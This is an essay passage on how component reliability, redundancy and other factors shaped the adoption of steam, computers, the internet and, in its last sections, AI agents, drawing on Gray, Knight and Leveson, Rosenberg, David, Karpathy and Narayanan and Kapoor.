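Suppose each machine is wrong 10 percent of the time and each voting device fails 1 percent of the time. A majority vote among three machines cuts the error to 3.7 percent. Voting again among three such groups cuts it to 1.4 percent, and a third round cuts it to 1.1 percent. The error never falls below 1 percent, because the last voting device still fails that often. If the voting devices fail at least one time in six, repeated voting eventually raises the error toward 50 percent.

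A whole computer is harder to protect, because errors can spread from one operation to the next. Tripling the parts at every step would work if each part failed less than 0.73 percent of the time, but a calculation 160 steps long would need more parts than there are electrons in the universe. Von Neumann therefore proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of thousands of wires. If its parts failed once in 200 operations, a computer of 2,500 tubes would need about 14,000 copies of each part to run eight hours without an error. He called this impractical with the technology of the time.

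These parts were imaginary and far worse than real ones. Hamming's relays failed about once in two or three million operations. The bundles could work only if their parts failed less than about 1.07 percent of the time, which is a true reliability threshold, but ordinary relays had passed it long before. With parts more reliable than that, engineers could in principle make a computer as reliable as they liked by adding more parts. In the summary by Gacs and Reif (1988), replacing a circuit of *n* perfect parts takes on the order of *n* log *n* unreliable ones, so the number of extra parts per original part grows only slowly as the circuit gets bigger.

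### Two votes out of three

With a perfect voting device and three independent units that each work with probability *p*, the group works with probability

3p² − 2p³

If three units make errors independently and the system takes the majority answer, units that are each right 90 percent of the time produce a correct result 97.2 percent of the time. Voting makes the result worse when each unit is right only 40 percent of the time. The system is then correct just 35 percent of the time, because a majority of the units is usually wrong.

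Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, worked out how to apply majority voting to computers that nobody could repair during a job, such as those in spacecraft. If the job takes as long as the computer's mean time between failures, a single computer has a 37 percent chance of finishing it, and three complete computers with a majority vote at the end have only a 31 percent chance. Splitting the computer into 60 equal sections, tripling each one and voting after each raises the chance to 95 percent. This takes about as much equipment as three complete computers, but a fault in one section no longer disables a whole computer. The computer that guided the Saturn V moon rocket used voting of this kind.

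All these gains depend on the units failing independently. In the next table, some of each unit's failures are shared, meaning the same fault makes all three fail at once.

| Share of failures common to all three units | Failures per 1,000 jobs, units at 90% | Failures per 1,000 jobs, units at 99% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 0.3 |
| One tenth | 33 | 1.2 |
| Half | 58 | 5.1 |
| All | 100 | 10 |

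If every failure is shared, the two extra units do not improve reliability. Shared failures also raise the system's failure rate proportionally more when the units are more reliable. If a tenth of each unit's failures are shared, the system's failure rate rises by less than a fifth with units that are 90 percent reliable, but roughly quadruples with units that are 99 percent reliable.

Copies of a program share all its mistakes, so some engineers proposed having separate teams write different programs for the same job and taking a vote among their outputs. Knight and Leveson reported the best test of this idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to decide whether radar signals came from a threatening missile. Each program had to pass 200 tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million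 cases.

The programs were right 99.93 percent of the time on average. If they had failed independently, at least two should have failed together in about 126 of the million cases. Instead, at least two failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many, and in two cases eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults involved more than one program. People working separately had found the same parts of the problem difficult. For example, several programmers had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one forgot that the angle the points form could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

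Knight and Leveson concluded that voting among programs may help much less than the formula predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson defended it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could establish independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs. The question has become practical again because AI has made extra versions of a program easy to write, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports.

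### Transistors and chips

Better parts also accounted for much of the improvement in reliability. Bell Laboratories built TRADIC, one of the first computers to use transistors instead of tubes, for the Air Force in 1954. It had about 700 transistors and 10,000 diodes, and only 17 of them failed in two years. That is one failure for every 11 million hours of use, added up across all the parts, compared with one for about every 860,000 hours for ENIAC's tubes. The comparison somewhat overstates the transistor's advantage, because most of TRADIC's parts were diodes, which are simpler.

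The integrated circuit, or chip, put many transistors and their connections on one piece of silicon. The average price of a chip fell from about $50 in 1962 to $2.33 in 1968, while the number of transistors on it rose. Making the connections all at once in a factory, instead of soldering joints by hand, made chips both cheaper and more reliable. Hand soldering was expensive, and bad joints had been one of ENIAC's worst problems.

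Chips became cheaper and more reliable at the same time, so sales totals cannot show which change attracted buyers, but the order in which customers arrived offers a clue. In 1962 the US military bought essentially all the chips sold, for missiles and other equipment in which weight and failures mattered more than price. By 1968 its share had fallen to about 37 percent. Ordinary businesses started buying as the price dropped, which suggests that price had held them back more than reliability had. But by then military testing had also made the chips more dependable.

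Designers used part of the improvement in components to build bigger computers instead of more reliable ones. In 1962 Lyons and Vanderkulk put the mean time between failures of existing systems at only about a hundred hours, roughly ten times Whirlwind's figure. Replacing every tube in an old design with a better part might have produced a much larger gain.

### Why Tandem's computers stopped

By the 1980s companies could buy computers designed to keep running when a part failed. Tandem Computers sold the best-known ones. Jim Gray, who worked there, studied their failures in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985). Over seven months, customers with more than 2,000 systems reported 166 failures, or one for every 7.8 years that a system ran. Gray estimated from interviews that customers reported only about half of all failures, which lowers the figure to 3.8 years, compared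 with a week or two for a conventional large computer.

About a third of the failures came from new products whose faults the makers were still fixing. Gray set these aside, along with failures of disks that had no duplicate, and classified the remaining 107:

| Cause | Share of failures | Average time between such failures |
|---|---|---|
| Administration | 42% | 31 years |
| Software | 25% | 50 years |
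| Hardware | 18% | 73 years |
| Power, communications and buildings | 14% | 87 years |
| Unknown | 3% | – |

Rounding makes the shares add up to more than 100 percent. Administration includes maintenance (25 percent), operators' mistakes (9 percent) and incorrect setup (8 percent). Gray suspected that operators were hiding some of their errors, so the human share was probably higher than these figures show.

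The hardware in Tandem's machines still broke often. Gray calculated that about 50,000 hardware faults must have occurred, or roughly one every nine or ten days in each system. Fewer than one in a thousand stopped the computer, so the machines were much more reliable than their parts.

Tandem needed only two copies of each part, compared with von Neumann's thousands, because its engineers divided the computer into sections so that a fault in one could not spread, and designed each section to stop as soon as it detected an error. When one copy stopped, the computer could use the other without a vote.

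Software needed different treatment, because two copies of a program running in step will hit the same mistake together. Gray noticed that most faults in well-tested programs depend on rare coincidences, such as two messages arriving at almost the same moment, and disappear on a second try. He checked the error logs of a program that managed printing on several dozen systems and found that only one of 132 faults recurred when a backup copy repeated the work.

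A retry can do harm if the first attempt has already changed something. A bank transfer that fails halfway may have taken money from one account without adding it to the other. Tandem therefore grouped such steps into transactions, which either finish completely or leave the data unchanged. When a program failed, the system undid its unfinished transactions and the backup restarted them from the beginning.

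Gray had no comparable remedy for staff mistakes, beyond making the computers simpler so that people had less to do. Tandem seems to have acted on this. Gray (1990) found in *A census of Tandem system availability between 1985 and 1990* that software now caused 62 percent of reported failures and operations 15 percent, while hardware faults and hardware maintenance were no longer major causes.

Shared faults remained a problem for other makers. *Failure analysis and modeling of a VAXcluster system* (1990) attributed more than 46 percent of the failures in a group of linked computers to resources that the machines shared. About 40 percent of the failures came in bursts that affected several machines. The system was available 99.3 percent of the time, so it was down for about 42 hours in 250 days.

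### Personal computers

Offices bought millions of personal computers even though they were much less dependable than Tandem's machines. The basic IBM PC cost $1,565 in 1981. About a quarter of American workers used a computer at work in 1984 and nearly half did by 1993, though some of them used terminals connected to a larger machine. Economists still argue about how much these computers raised productivity.

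Good measurements of how often early PCs crashed are scarce. In a laboratory test that Microsoft paid for around 1999, PCs ran for an average of 216 hours between failures with Windows 98 and 2,893 hours with the new Windows 2000. PCs had already spread through offices before this thirteenfold gain, contrary to the claim that reliability had to come first.

Windows 98 failed about as often per hour of running as the conventional large computers of 1985. Tandem's systems ran about 150 times longer between failures, even on Gray's lower estimate. Businesses could therefore buy far more reliable computers, but they still bought PCs for most desks.

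One reason is that each crash wasted little time. Suppose 500 people share a large computer that fails once every two weeks. Gray described a typical failure in which it took 90 minutes for everyone to get back to work, so together they lose 750 hours. With a PC each that fails every 216 hours, they have about 185 crashes in two 40-hour weeks. If they save their work every 15 minutes and take five minutes to restart, each crash wastes an average of 12.5 minutes, and the total loss is only 39 hours.

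The calculation leaves out the hours people spent getting PCs repaired. Anyone who forgot to save could also lose a day's work. But users could usually see that a PC had failed, restart it, and continue from a saved copy. A PC that silently changed numbers in a spreadsheet would have been much harder to tolerate.

### Best effort and the telephone

The internet grew quickly with an even weaker guarantee of reliability, called best-effort delivery. It divides data into packets and passes them from one computer to the next, and any of those computers may drop a packet when it is too busy. Bell, by contrast, designed its first large electronic telephone exchange, which opened in 1965, to be out of service for no more than two hours in 40 years, an availability of 99.9994 percent. Richard Kuhn, a government computer scientist, later calculated from outage reports that the American telephone network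 was available more than 99.999 percent of the time between 1992 and 1994.

Vern Paxson, a network researcher, traced 20,000 file transfers among 35 internet sites. About 2.7 percent of packets were lost in December 1994 and 5.2 percent in late 1995. The chance of a serious routing problem rose from 1.5 to 3.3 percent over the same period. The internet became less reliable in a year when the number of computers on it roughly doubled.

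The computers at each end recovered most of the lost packets. The sender numbers its packets and resends any that the receiver doesn't confirm. If 5 percent of packets are lost at random, a file of 100 packets has only a 0.6 percent chance of arriving complete on the first try. Sending each packet up to five times raises the chance to 99.997 percent. Real losses tend to come in bursts, so the sender may have to wait before trying again. Gray described the same method in Tandem's systems, which used it because communication lines were the least reliable part of a large computer network.

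The internet therefore shows that the network itself did not have to become reliable, but not that users could do without reliable file transfers. They got those from software that cost almost nothing to copy. The internet also depended on the telephone companies, since homes and offices usually connected over their lines. Resending lost packets was much less useful for live conversation, because a resent packet may arrive too late to be worth hearing.

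### Who still needed more

Gray listed patient monitoring, industrial process control and online transaction processing among the jobs that conventional computers could not do well enough. These computers were available about 99.6 percent of the time, but a 90-minute stoppage every week or two was unacceptable in a steel mill, and failures tended to come when demand was highest. Banks paid for duplicate machines and lines for the same reason. Customers could not use a teller machine that was down, and it was a worse problem if a machine recorded a withdrawal twice.

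Where a mistake could kill, designers often made computers stop rather than risk wrong output. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system near Gothenburg that ran two separately written programs and turned the signals red if they disagreed. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 also compared the results of two programs, and disconnected themselves if the results differed too much. Stopping was safer in both cases because a train could wait at a red signal and an A310's crew could still land by a backup procedure.

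Gray's list also included electronic mail, which soon moved to much cheaper machines. If an internet mail server cannot reach its destination, it keeps the message and tries again, often for several days, so an outage that would have ruined a batch of steel only delayed the mail.

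## How historians and economists explain the delay

*Time for a Change*, a study of how innovations spread, cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations in which the typical gap between invention and first commercial use was about 15 to 40 years. General use took longer still. Most historians and economists explain this second delay by what people had to build, learn or invent around the new machine. Several also give reliability a role, but usually as one part of a larger improvement.

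### A sudden start or a long improvement

Rostow's take-off is the best-known account of a sudden start to industrial growth. In *The Stages of Economic Growth* (1960), he dated Britain's take-off to about 1783–1802. He claimed that investment rose from about 5 percent of national income to more than 10 percent, while a few fast-growing industries, led by cotton, drove growth in the rest of the economy. Boulton and Watt began selling rotary engines in the same years, which made steam seem a likely cause.

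But there was too little steam power in 1800 to have had that effect. Engines then made up only 3.4 percent of the capital in British mining and manufacturing, according to Nuvolari's *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*. Von Tunzelmann estimated that they saved a fraction of 1 percent of national income. Inventors had designed most of the famous textile machines to run on older sources of power. Simon Kuznets, a pioneer of national income statistics, also doubted that investment had jumped so abruptly.

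The economic historian Joel Mokyr offers a different explanation. According to the Nobel Prize (2025) committee's account of his work, growth became sustained once several conditions first occurred together, including close contact between science and production and a society that welcomed new technology. Neither Rostow's account nor Mokyr's depends on engines reaching a certain level of reliability.

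The economist Nathan Rosenberg gave reliability a larger role. He argued that new technologies start out crude and that most of their economic value comes from a long series of later improvements. Some require what he called learning by using. In Hall's (2003) summary, part of a survey of diffusion research, people learn how an innovation behaves in different settings, and their experience leads to changes in the original design.

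Rosenberg's main example was the airliner. Nobody could tell from tests on the ground how long a new jet engine could safely go between overhauls. Airlines started with short intervals and lengthened them as they gained experience, so the same engine spent more of its life in the air. If a technology improves this way, somebody has to use it before it is fully dependable.

Rosenberg also pointed out that rapid improvement can slow sales. A machine that costs 100 and saves its owner 15 a year for ten years is worth buying. But if next year's model will cost the same and save 20 a year, the buyer gains more by waiting. Sales may then pick up when improvement slows, and a historian could easily mistake that moment for the one when the machine became good enough.

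### The weakest part of the system

Thomas Hughes attributed delay to the parts of a system that lag behind the rest. In *Networks of Power* (1983), a history of electricity supply in the United States, Germany and Britain, he called such a part a reverse salient, a military term for a section of an advancing front that has fallen behind. Engineers concentrate on that part because improving the others does little good until they fix it.

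To reduce the cost of copper in his system, Edison ran two 110-volt circuits together, with a shared third wire between them. The outer wires then carried power at twice the voltage, so each needed only a quarter as much copper for the same percentage loss. Even with a third wire of the same thickness, the system used three-eighths as much copper as before. One station still could not supply a whole region, a problem solved by a rival system, alternating current.

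The lagging part can also be the one that breaks down most often. Suppose a system needs all four of its parts to work, and three work 99.9 percent of the time while the fourth works 90 percent of the time. The whole system works 89.7 percent of the time. Making the three good parts perfect raises this only to 90 percent, but improving the bad one to 99 percent raises it to 98.7 percent. The magnetic tape equipment that delayed LEO and UNIVAC was such a part.

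Hughes's idea therefore shows how adoption could jump after engineers improved a single component. But it does not imply that unreliability was the usual obstacle, since the reverse salient in his best-known case was the cost of sending power over a distance. The critical component is also much easier to identify afterwards than at the time.

### Waiting for other inventions

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg introduced the theory of general-purpose technologies in a 1995 paper. They argued that the makers of such a technology and the industries that use it depend on each other's inventions. A chip maker has more reason to improve its chips if other firms are designing products around them, and those firms have more reason to design such products if they expect better chips. Neither side receives the full benefit of its own work, so both tend to invest too little and too late.

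Greater reliability is one of the improvements that can make users' inventions worthwhile. David and Wright note that in some later models, the early phase is slow partly because adopters face risks that decline only as suppliers improve the technology and cut its cost. Other explanations include the effort of developing the new technology, the need to adapt it to each industry, and the loss of value of old machines and skills.

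Helpman and Trajtenberg (1994), in *A Time to Sow and a Time to Reap*, built a model with a true threshold, but it concerns complementary inputs, such as the specialized machines and components that go with a new technology. In a simplified version, output per worker is

A × n^((1 − α)/α)

where *A* is the quality of the technology, *n* is the number of inputs available for it, and *α*, between 0 and 1, measures how easily one input can replace another. If *α* is 0.5, output per worker is simply *A* times *n*. Suppose the old technology has a quality of 1 and 100 inputs, and the new one has a quality of 2. Producers should switch when the new technology has more than 50 inputs of its own.

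Better reliability would count as an increase in *A*. If it raised the quality from 2 to 2.5, producers would need only 40 inputs before switching. Industry could therefore adopt the technology because it became more reliable, or because more inputs became available, even if its reliability stayed the same. In the meantime, output may stall or fall because the people developing the inputs are not producing goods.

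In *Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, Helpman and Trajtenberg extended the model to industries that adopt at different times and applied it to the transistor. Makers of hearing aids and computers adopted it early, while the telephone and car industries were slower. This is roughly the order we would expect if each industry waited until transistors were reliable enough for its needs. People with hearing aids gained a lot from smaller devices and lower battery use, and could replace one that failed, whereas a telephone exchange had to run for decades. But telephone companies also had a lot of working equipment they were in no hurry to scrap, so the order doesn't show whether reliability or existing equipment was the bigger obstacle.

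Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey argue in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy* that a slowdown is inevitable only in the early models. Of these economists, they come closest to proposing a general threshold. They define a general-purpose technology partly by its crude beginning, and argue that it will not spread through the economy unless people can make it efficient enough. They give hydrogen fuel cells as an example of a technology that had the potential to spread but had not become efficient enough.

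This condition is broader than reliability, and they don't quantify it. They also don't expect a sharp transition. In their view, the computer clearly became a general-purpose technology between 1950 and 1990, but people can reasonably disagree about when.

### The computer and the missing productivity

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics" (quoted in Kishtainy 2025, *A New Industrial Revolution?*). This became known as the Solow paradox, or productivity paradox.

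Paul David explained the delay in 1990 by comparing the computer with the dynamo. An observer in 1900 could also have complained that electricity was not raising productivity. Only 3 percent of homes then had electric light, according to David's figures as cited in the newsletter article *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, and the surge in factory productivity was still two decades away.

Computers were still a small part of business equipment when economists began to worry about the paradox. David and Wright report that computers and related office machines provided at most 1.5 percent of the services of American business equipment in 1979, but 13.8 percent in 1990. They judge that computers had spread about as far by the late 1980s as electricity had in American factories at the start of the twentieth century.

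In this account, reliability became more important after factories reorganized. The new electric plants were vulnerable to disruption because materials moved quickly from one machine to the next. David and Wright argue that this made employers value mature, dependable workers who would stay in their jobs.

The comparison between electricity and computing does not make a productivity surge inevitable. David stresses in *Computer and Dynamo* that each transition depends on particular earlier choices and events. He and Wright warn that the similarity in adoption figures may be a coincidence. They suggest that the personal computer created a problem of its own, because its makers designed it for general use and left users to adapt it to particular jobs.

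Kishtainy similarly argues that steam had little effect on the economy at first because the industries that used it were small and its full benefits required workers to move into factories. He adds that computing raised productivity unusually quickly by comparison.

Some of the missing productivity may have been a measurement problem. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that official data understate productivity growth when a general-purpose technology is new and overstate it later, because firms have to invest in things that national accounts measure badly, such as new processes, products, business models and skills.

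Suppose a firm's 100 workers produce 100 units a year. The firm moves ten of them off production for a year to redesign its procedures around computers, and output falls to 90 units. Measured productivity drops by 10 percent, although the ten workers have created something of lasting value. If the firm later produces 115 units with the same 100 workers, the whole increase shows up as higher productivity, even though part of it is the return on the earlier work.

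Adjusting for intangible investments related to computer hardware and software raises the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9 percent. The 2018 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues puts the adjustment at 11.3 percent for the end of 2004 and finds a stronger effect for software than for hardware.

The J-curve can't show whether unreliability contributed to the delay. If the ten workers had spent the year correcting the computer's mistakes, output would also have fallen to 90, but their work would have produced nothing lasting. To tell whether workers were reorganizing or correcting mistakes, economists would need to know how they spent their time.

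### Is steam a good example?

Alessandro Nuvolari, who has also studied the spread of steam engines, argues that the theory of general-purpose technologies fits steam poorly. Mining, textiles and metalworking had more than 80 percent of Britain's steam engines in 1800, and still had about 71 percent of its industrial steam power in 1907. Crafts and Mills, economists sympathetic to the theory, concluded in 2004 that it was "surely misconceived" to base an account of nineteenth-century British growth mainly on steam.

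Steam power was also several technologies, which improved unevenly across uses. Nuvolari separates the low-pressure engines of Newcomen and Watt from the high-pressure engines that followed, and argues that mines, factories and ships each developed high-pressure steam in their own way. Improvements did not always transfer from one use to another. In 1851 Corliss tried his valve gear, which worked well in factories, on a locomotive called the *Advance*. Alexander Holley, one of the machinists who worked on it, joked that it had 365 valves, one to break down each day of the year.

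The same mechanism was dependable in a mill but far too unreliable on a railway, which weakens the idea that steam as a whole passed a reliability threshold. Nuvolari prefers to explain industrial growth by what the Swedish economist Erik Dahmén called development blocks, or groups of activities that stimulate one another. In the first industrial revolution, the block consisted of machinery, machine tools, steam engines, coal and iron. Better machine tools, for example, could make engines cheaper, more efficient and more reliable at once.

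Economic historians have also questioned the category of "general-purpose technology". Alexander Field points out that a single-purpose invention such as the cotton gin can matter enormously, while a felt-tipped pen has many uses but little economic effect. Bekar and colleagues reply that their definition excludes the pen because it has close substitutes. By that standard, steam would not have qualified in most British mills in 1800, because the mills could use waterwheels instead.

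David Edgerton argues in *The Shock of the Old* (2006) that historians pay too much attention to when people invented things and too little to what people used. By Nuvolari's figures, British industry had more than 9 million horsepower of steam in 1907, 25 years after Pearl Street opened. A history of use would therefore put 1907 in the age of steam rather than the age of electricity, where a history of inventions would put it.

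The length of a delay therefore depends on the starting date. Steam took well over a century to become widespread in manufacturing, counting from Savery's patent of 1698, but half as long counting from the first engines that could turn a shaft evenly. Edgerton also insists on comparing each technology with its alternatives. Waterwheels and hand tools kept improving or stayed cheap, so people who kept using them were not necessarily waiting for anything.

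Edgerton also treats maintenance as central. Historians who look only at changes in a machine's design will miss the work of the mechanics who kept it running.

### Who decides what counts as reliable?

Buyers have to act on what they believe about a machine's reliability, and sociologists have studied how people come to agree on how reliable a machine is. Trevor Pinch argued in 1993 that every test depends on a judgment that the test resembles real use. Engineers can measure how a machine performs on the test stand, but they have to argue that it will perform the same way elsewhere.

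Donald MacKenzie showed how such arguments work in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a history of missile guidance. The United States tested its long-range missiles by firing them from California toward the Marshall Islands, but in a war they would have flown north over the Arctic. Supporters of the missiles treated the two flights as similar enough, while critics, some of whom preferred bombers, emphasized the differences. Nobody could settle the matter by experiment without firing missiles toward the Soviet Union.

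John Downer found similar disagreements in a much more ordinary test. Engine makers fire dead birds into a running jet engine to see whether it survives. They and the regulators have to decide how many birds to use, how heavy and how fast the birds should be, and then whether the result represents what would happen if the engine hit a real flock.

The higher the required reliability, the more trials it takes to demonstrate. A machine that is 99 percent reliable has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 jobs without a failure. A buyer therefore needs to see roughly 300 successes in a row to be 95 percent confident that a machine is at least 99 percent reliable. For the same confidence in 99.9 percent reliability, the buyer needs about 3,000.

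Aviation rules require catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion hours of flight. One aircraft would have to fly for more than 300,000 years without such a failure to demonstrate this with the same confidence. Downer argues that confidence in new airliners comes from the service records of earlier ones, because manufacturers change their designs slowly. This is close to Rosenberg's learning by using, except that users learn how reliable the machine already is.

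Sales can therefore rise because buyers trust a machine more, even if it fails as often as before. A certificate, a warranty or a few years of good service at a neighbor's factory may be enough. Such assurances can be misleading, as when the Air Force's UNIVAC passed its acceptance test and then broke down often in daily use.

The work of sociologists of testing means that historians need evidence of what buyers believed as well as records of how often machines failed. These sociologists do not claim that people can declare any machine reliable, and a failure as obvious as a burst boiler is hard to dispute.

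### Separating reliability from cost and reorganization

To show that reliability, rather than cost or reorganization, limited adoption, a historian could consider what users would have done if offered the technology on different terms. The threshold formula suggests this approach.

| Imagined offer | What the answer would show | Nearest historical case |
|---|---|---|
| The existing machine, installed and run free of charge | If users refuse, it fails too often or does the job badly | Edison's free current, which customers accepted |
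| A perfect machine at the existing price | If users refuse, price or reorganization is an obstacle | The Robinsons' engine, which worked but burned too much coal |
| The existing machine at the existing price, for a new factory | If only new factories accept, existing plant is the obstacle | Japanese weavers who had never owned steam engines |

In the earlier example, the user who loses 40 from each failure needs 90 percent reliability, and would still need 88 percent if the machine cost nothing to run. Below 88 percent, no price cut is enough, so reliability is strictly the binding limit. At 89 percent, this user would adopt the machine if it either became one percentage point more reliable or cost half as much to run, so it makes little sense to call either reliability or cost the real obstacle.

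A strict reliability limit is more common where failures are expensive. The user who loses 990 from each failure needs 99.5 percent reliability at the normal running cost and 99.4 percent even if the machine is free, so price hardly matters. Historians should therefore expect much more evidence of a reliability limit in jobs such as payroll and air defense than in drainage or lighting.

Statistics on adoption rarely separate the causes of delay. Stokey (2018), in *Technology Diffusion*, reports that profitability, the initial investment and differences between industries explain very well how fast 12 industrial innovations spread. Reliability is not one of these factors, but a machine that breaks down often is less profitable, so the profitability measure may already reflect it. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*,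 describe the literature on general-purpose technologies as concentrating on how much it costs different firms to make the further inventions they need. That cost could also include the cost of working around failures.

Farm tractors show how hard it is to separate the causes of delay. Stokey cites research that attributes their slow adoption to cost and profitability. Tractors kept improving, and economists count such improvements as a fall in quality-adjusted price. That price fell most sharply early on, but this did not lead to widespread adoption. To isolate the effect of reliability, an economist would have to separate fewer breakdowns from more power, better tires and the other improvements included in the adjustment.

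High-pressure steam in Lancashire's cotton mills is a better test, because an 1841 price list makes it possible to rule out fuel and equipment costs as reasons for the delay. Benjamin Hick, an engine builder in Bolton, sold a 40-horsepower low-pressure engine with its boiler for £1,200 and a high-pressure version for £1,450. By Hick's figures, the low-pressure engine burned 14 pounds of coal per horsepower each hour and the high-pressure one only 5, which saved about 15 tons per horsepower in a normal working year. The high-pressure engine would have paid for itself if coal cost little more than a shilling a ton, and even poor coal cost more than that at the mine.

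Most mills still kept their low-pressure engines. Hick had an interest in making the new engine look good, but only a large error in his figures would reverse the result. William Fairbairn, a Manchester engineer who had long recommended high pressure, blamed "the fears and prejudices of the manufacturers." Nuvolari agrees that the main obstacle was engineers' resistance to the idea of high-pressure steam, not technical difficulty.

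Reliability may still have been part of the problem, because people who feared high-pressure steam were partly afraid of explosions. Uneven motion had been another obstacle. High-pressure engines ran unevenly when they were saving the most fuel, because the steam pushed hard at the start of each stroke and then expanded. Von Tunzelmann concluded that there was no satisfactory high-pressure engine for driving mills until the mid-1830s. Even after that, owners with working engines could reasonably wait for them to wear out before replacing them.

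Contracts can show which of these doubts mattered most to a buyer. In 1838 a London waterworks installed the city's first high-pressure pumping engine of the type used in Cornwall. The waterworks' engineer had visited the mines there and recommended the engine, but the reluctant managers agreed only on condition that it raise 90 million pounds of water by one foot for each bushel of coal, averaged over twelve months, with a penalty if it fell short. This suggests that they doubted the engine's fuel economy more than its reliability, since a guarantee of running hours would have protected them better against breakdowns.

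## The analogy applied to AI

People who argue that AI must become much more reliable before it changes the economy rely more on the example of self-driving cars than on steam, electricity or computers. In the October 2025 interview with Patel, Karpathy recalled that Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986, and that a car from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. Waymo still had very few cars on the road when he spoke. He said this was because a working demonstration is far easier to build than a product when failures have very serious consequences.

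### The march of nines

Each step in Karpathy's march of nines takes the same work but brings a smaller visible gain. Going from 90 to 99 percent reliability removes 90 failures per thousand attempts, while going from 99 to 99.9 percent removes nine. Karpathy thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in five years, or one every 20 to 30 months. At that pace, getting from 90 to 99.999 percent would take about seven to ten years.

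This is one engineer's impression of one project, and reliability was not the only obstacle to adoption. Karpathy said that Waymo's service was not yet economical. He also suspected that the cars depended on people in remote control rooms more than passengers realized.

Patel objected that other uses of AI might not take as long as self-driving cars. Much of the work on cars went into teaching them to see and to cope with unfamiliar situations. Current AI models learn much of this in their general training, so putting them into a new job might be more like taking a finished self-driving car to a new city. Unlike a car, an AI office assistant also doesn't have to react at once. Karpathy replied that the models still made too many mistakes for anyone to count on this. He thought important software needed as much care as driving, because one error could expose the Social Security numbers of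 hundreds of millions of people.

Within months Karpathy was much more positive about coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct programs in many steps. In a February 2026 post that Willison (2026) reproduced, he wrote that they "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he thought the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

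This claim is about a jump in one occupation, and it doesn't require a sudden leap in the models. If most programmers needed an agent that could work for a few hours without losing track, steady progress could have made agents good enough for many of them at about the same time. Programmers could also review the code, so they were not relying on the agents alone.

### Electricity as the model for AI

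Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both then computer scientists at Princeton, predict in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, even if the models improve quickly. People first have to turn a new method into useful products, and firms then have to change their habits, staff and procedures to use them.

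The main evidence from electricity in "AI as Normal Technology" is Paul David's account of factory redesign, in which breakdowns play little part. Electricity therefore supports the paper's forecast that AI will be adopted slowly, but it doesn't show that reliability will be the cause. The paper argues separately that reliability will slow adoption, based on what it calls the "capability-reliability gap", and uses cars and medicine as examples. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved by practicing, but they took more than two decades because each round on real roads had to be safe.

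The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which revealed the answer in testing but didn't help predict new cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor also listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, such as whether a defendant is likely to commit another crime. Most of these uses relied on simple methods that were decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor give safety as a major reason, since simple models are easier to test and understand. But organizations may also keep simple methods because they are cheap and work well enough.

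Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that slow adoption matters less than it seems, because ten years is still a short time and a gradual transition ends in the same place as a sudden one. He also thinks progress is unlikely to stall and leave AI a normal technology, and he objects to treating this as the expected outcome. This criticism does not fully apply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that adoption would be slow however fast the models improved.

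Patel objects that skilled immigrants find jobs or start companies without anyone having to redesign the economy for them. He thinks that billions of humanlike AI workers could do the same, and points out that Hong Kong and Shenzhen grew by more than 10 percent a year for decades when they had plenty of workers. Karpathy answered that Patel was assuming a sudden jump with no historical precedent. Patel replied that growth had risen from about 0.2 to 2 percent a year in the Industrial Revolution, without any single decisive invention.

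The disagreement depends on whether AI can make its own complementary investments. People had to redesign factories to suit electric motors, but an AI system might be able to redesign an office itself. The owner would then have to trust it with a long job in which mistakes are expensive, so reliability could matter more for AI than it did for electric motors.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

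Researchers use two very different measures of an agent's success over repeated attempts. The chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds is called pass@k, and the chance that all of them succeed is pass^k. If each try succeeds independently with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

An agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time has a 99.999 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five tries, but only a 59 percent chance of succeeding all five times.

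The gap also depends on how an agent's failures are spread across tasks. The agents in this table all succeed on half of their attempts:

| Pattern of success | At least one success in five | Five successes in five | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task works half the time | 97% | 3% | 0 |
| A third always work, a third never do, a third work half the time | 66% | 34% | 0.67 |
| Half the tasks always work, half never do | 50% | 50% | 1 |

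The pattern in the middle row is close to that of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on software tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. METR, an organization that evaluates AI, publishes these measurements on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The agent in the bottom row is better for routine work, because its owner can learn which jobs to give it. But the agent in the top row is better when someone can easily check answers and discard the bad ones.

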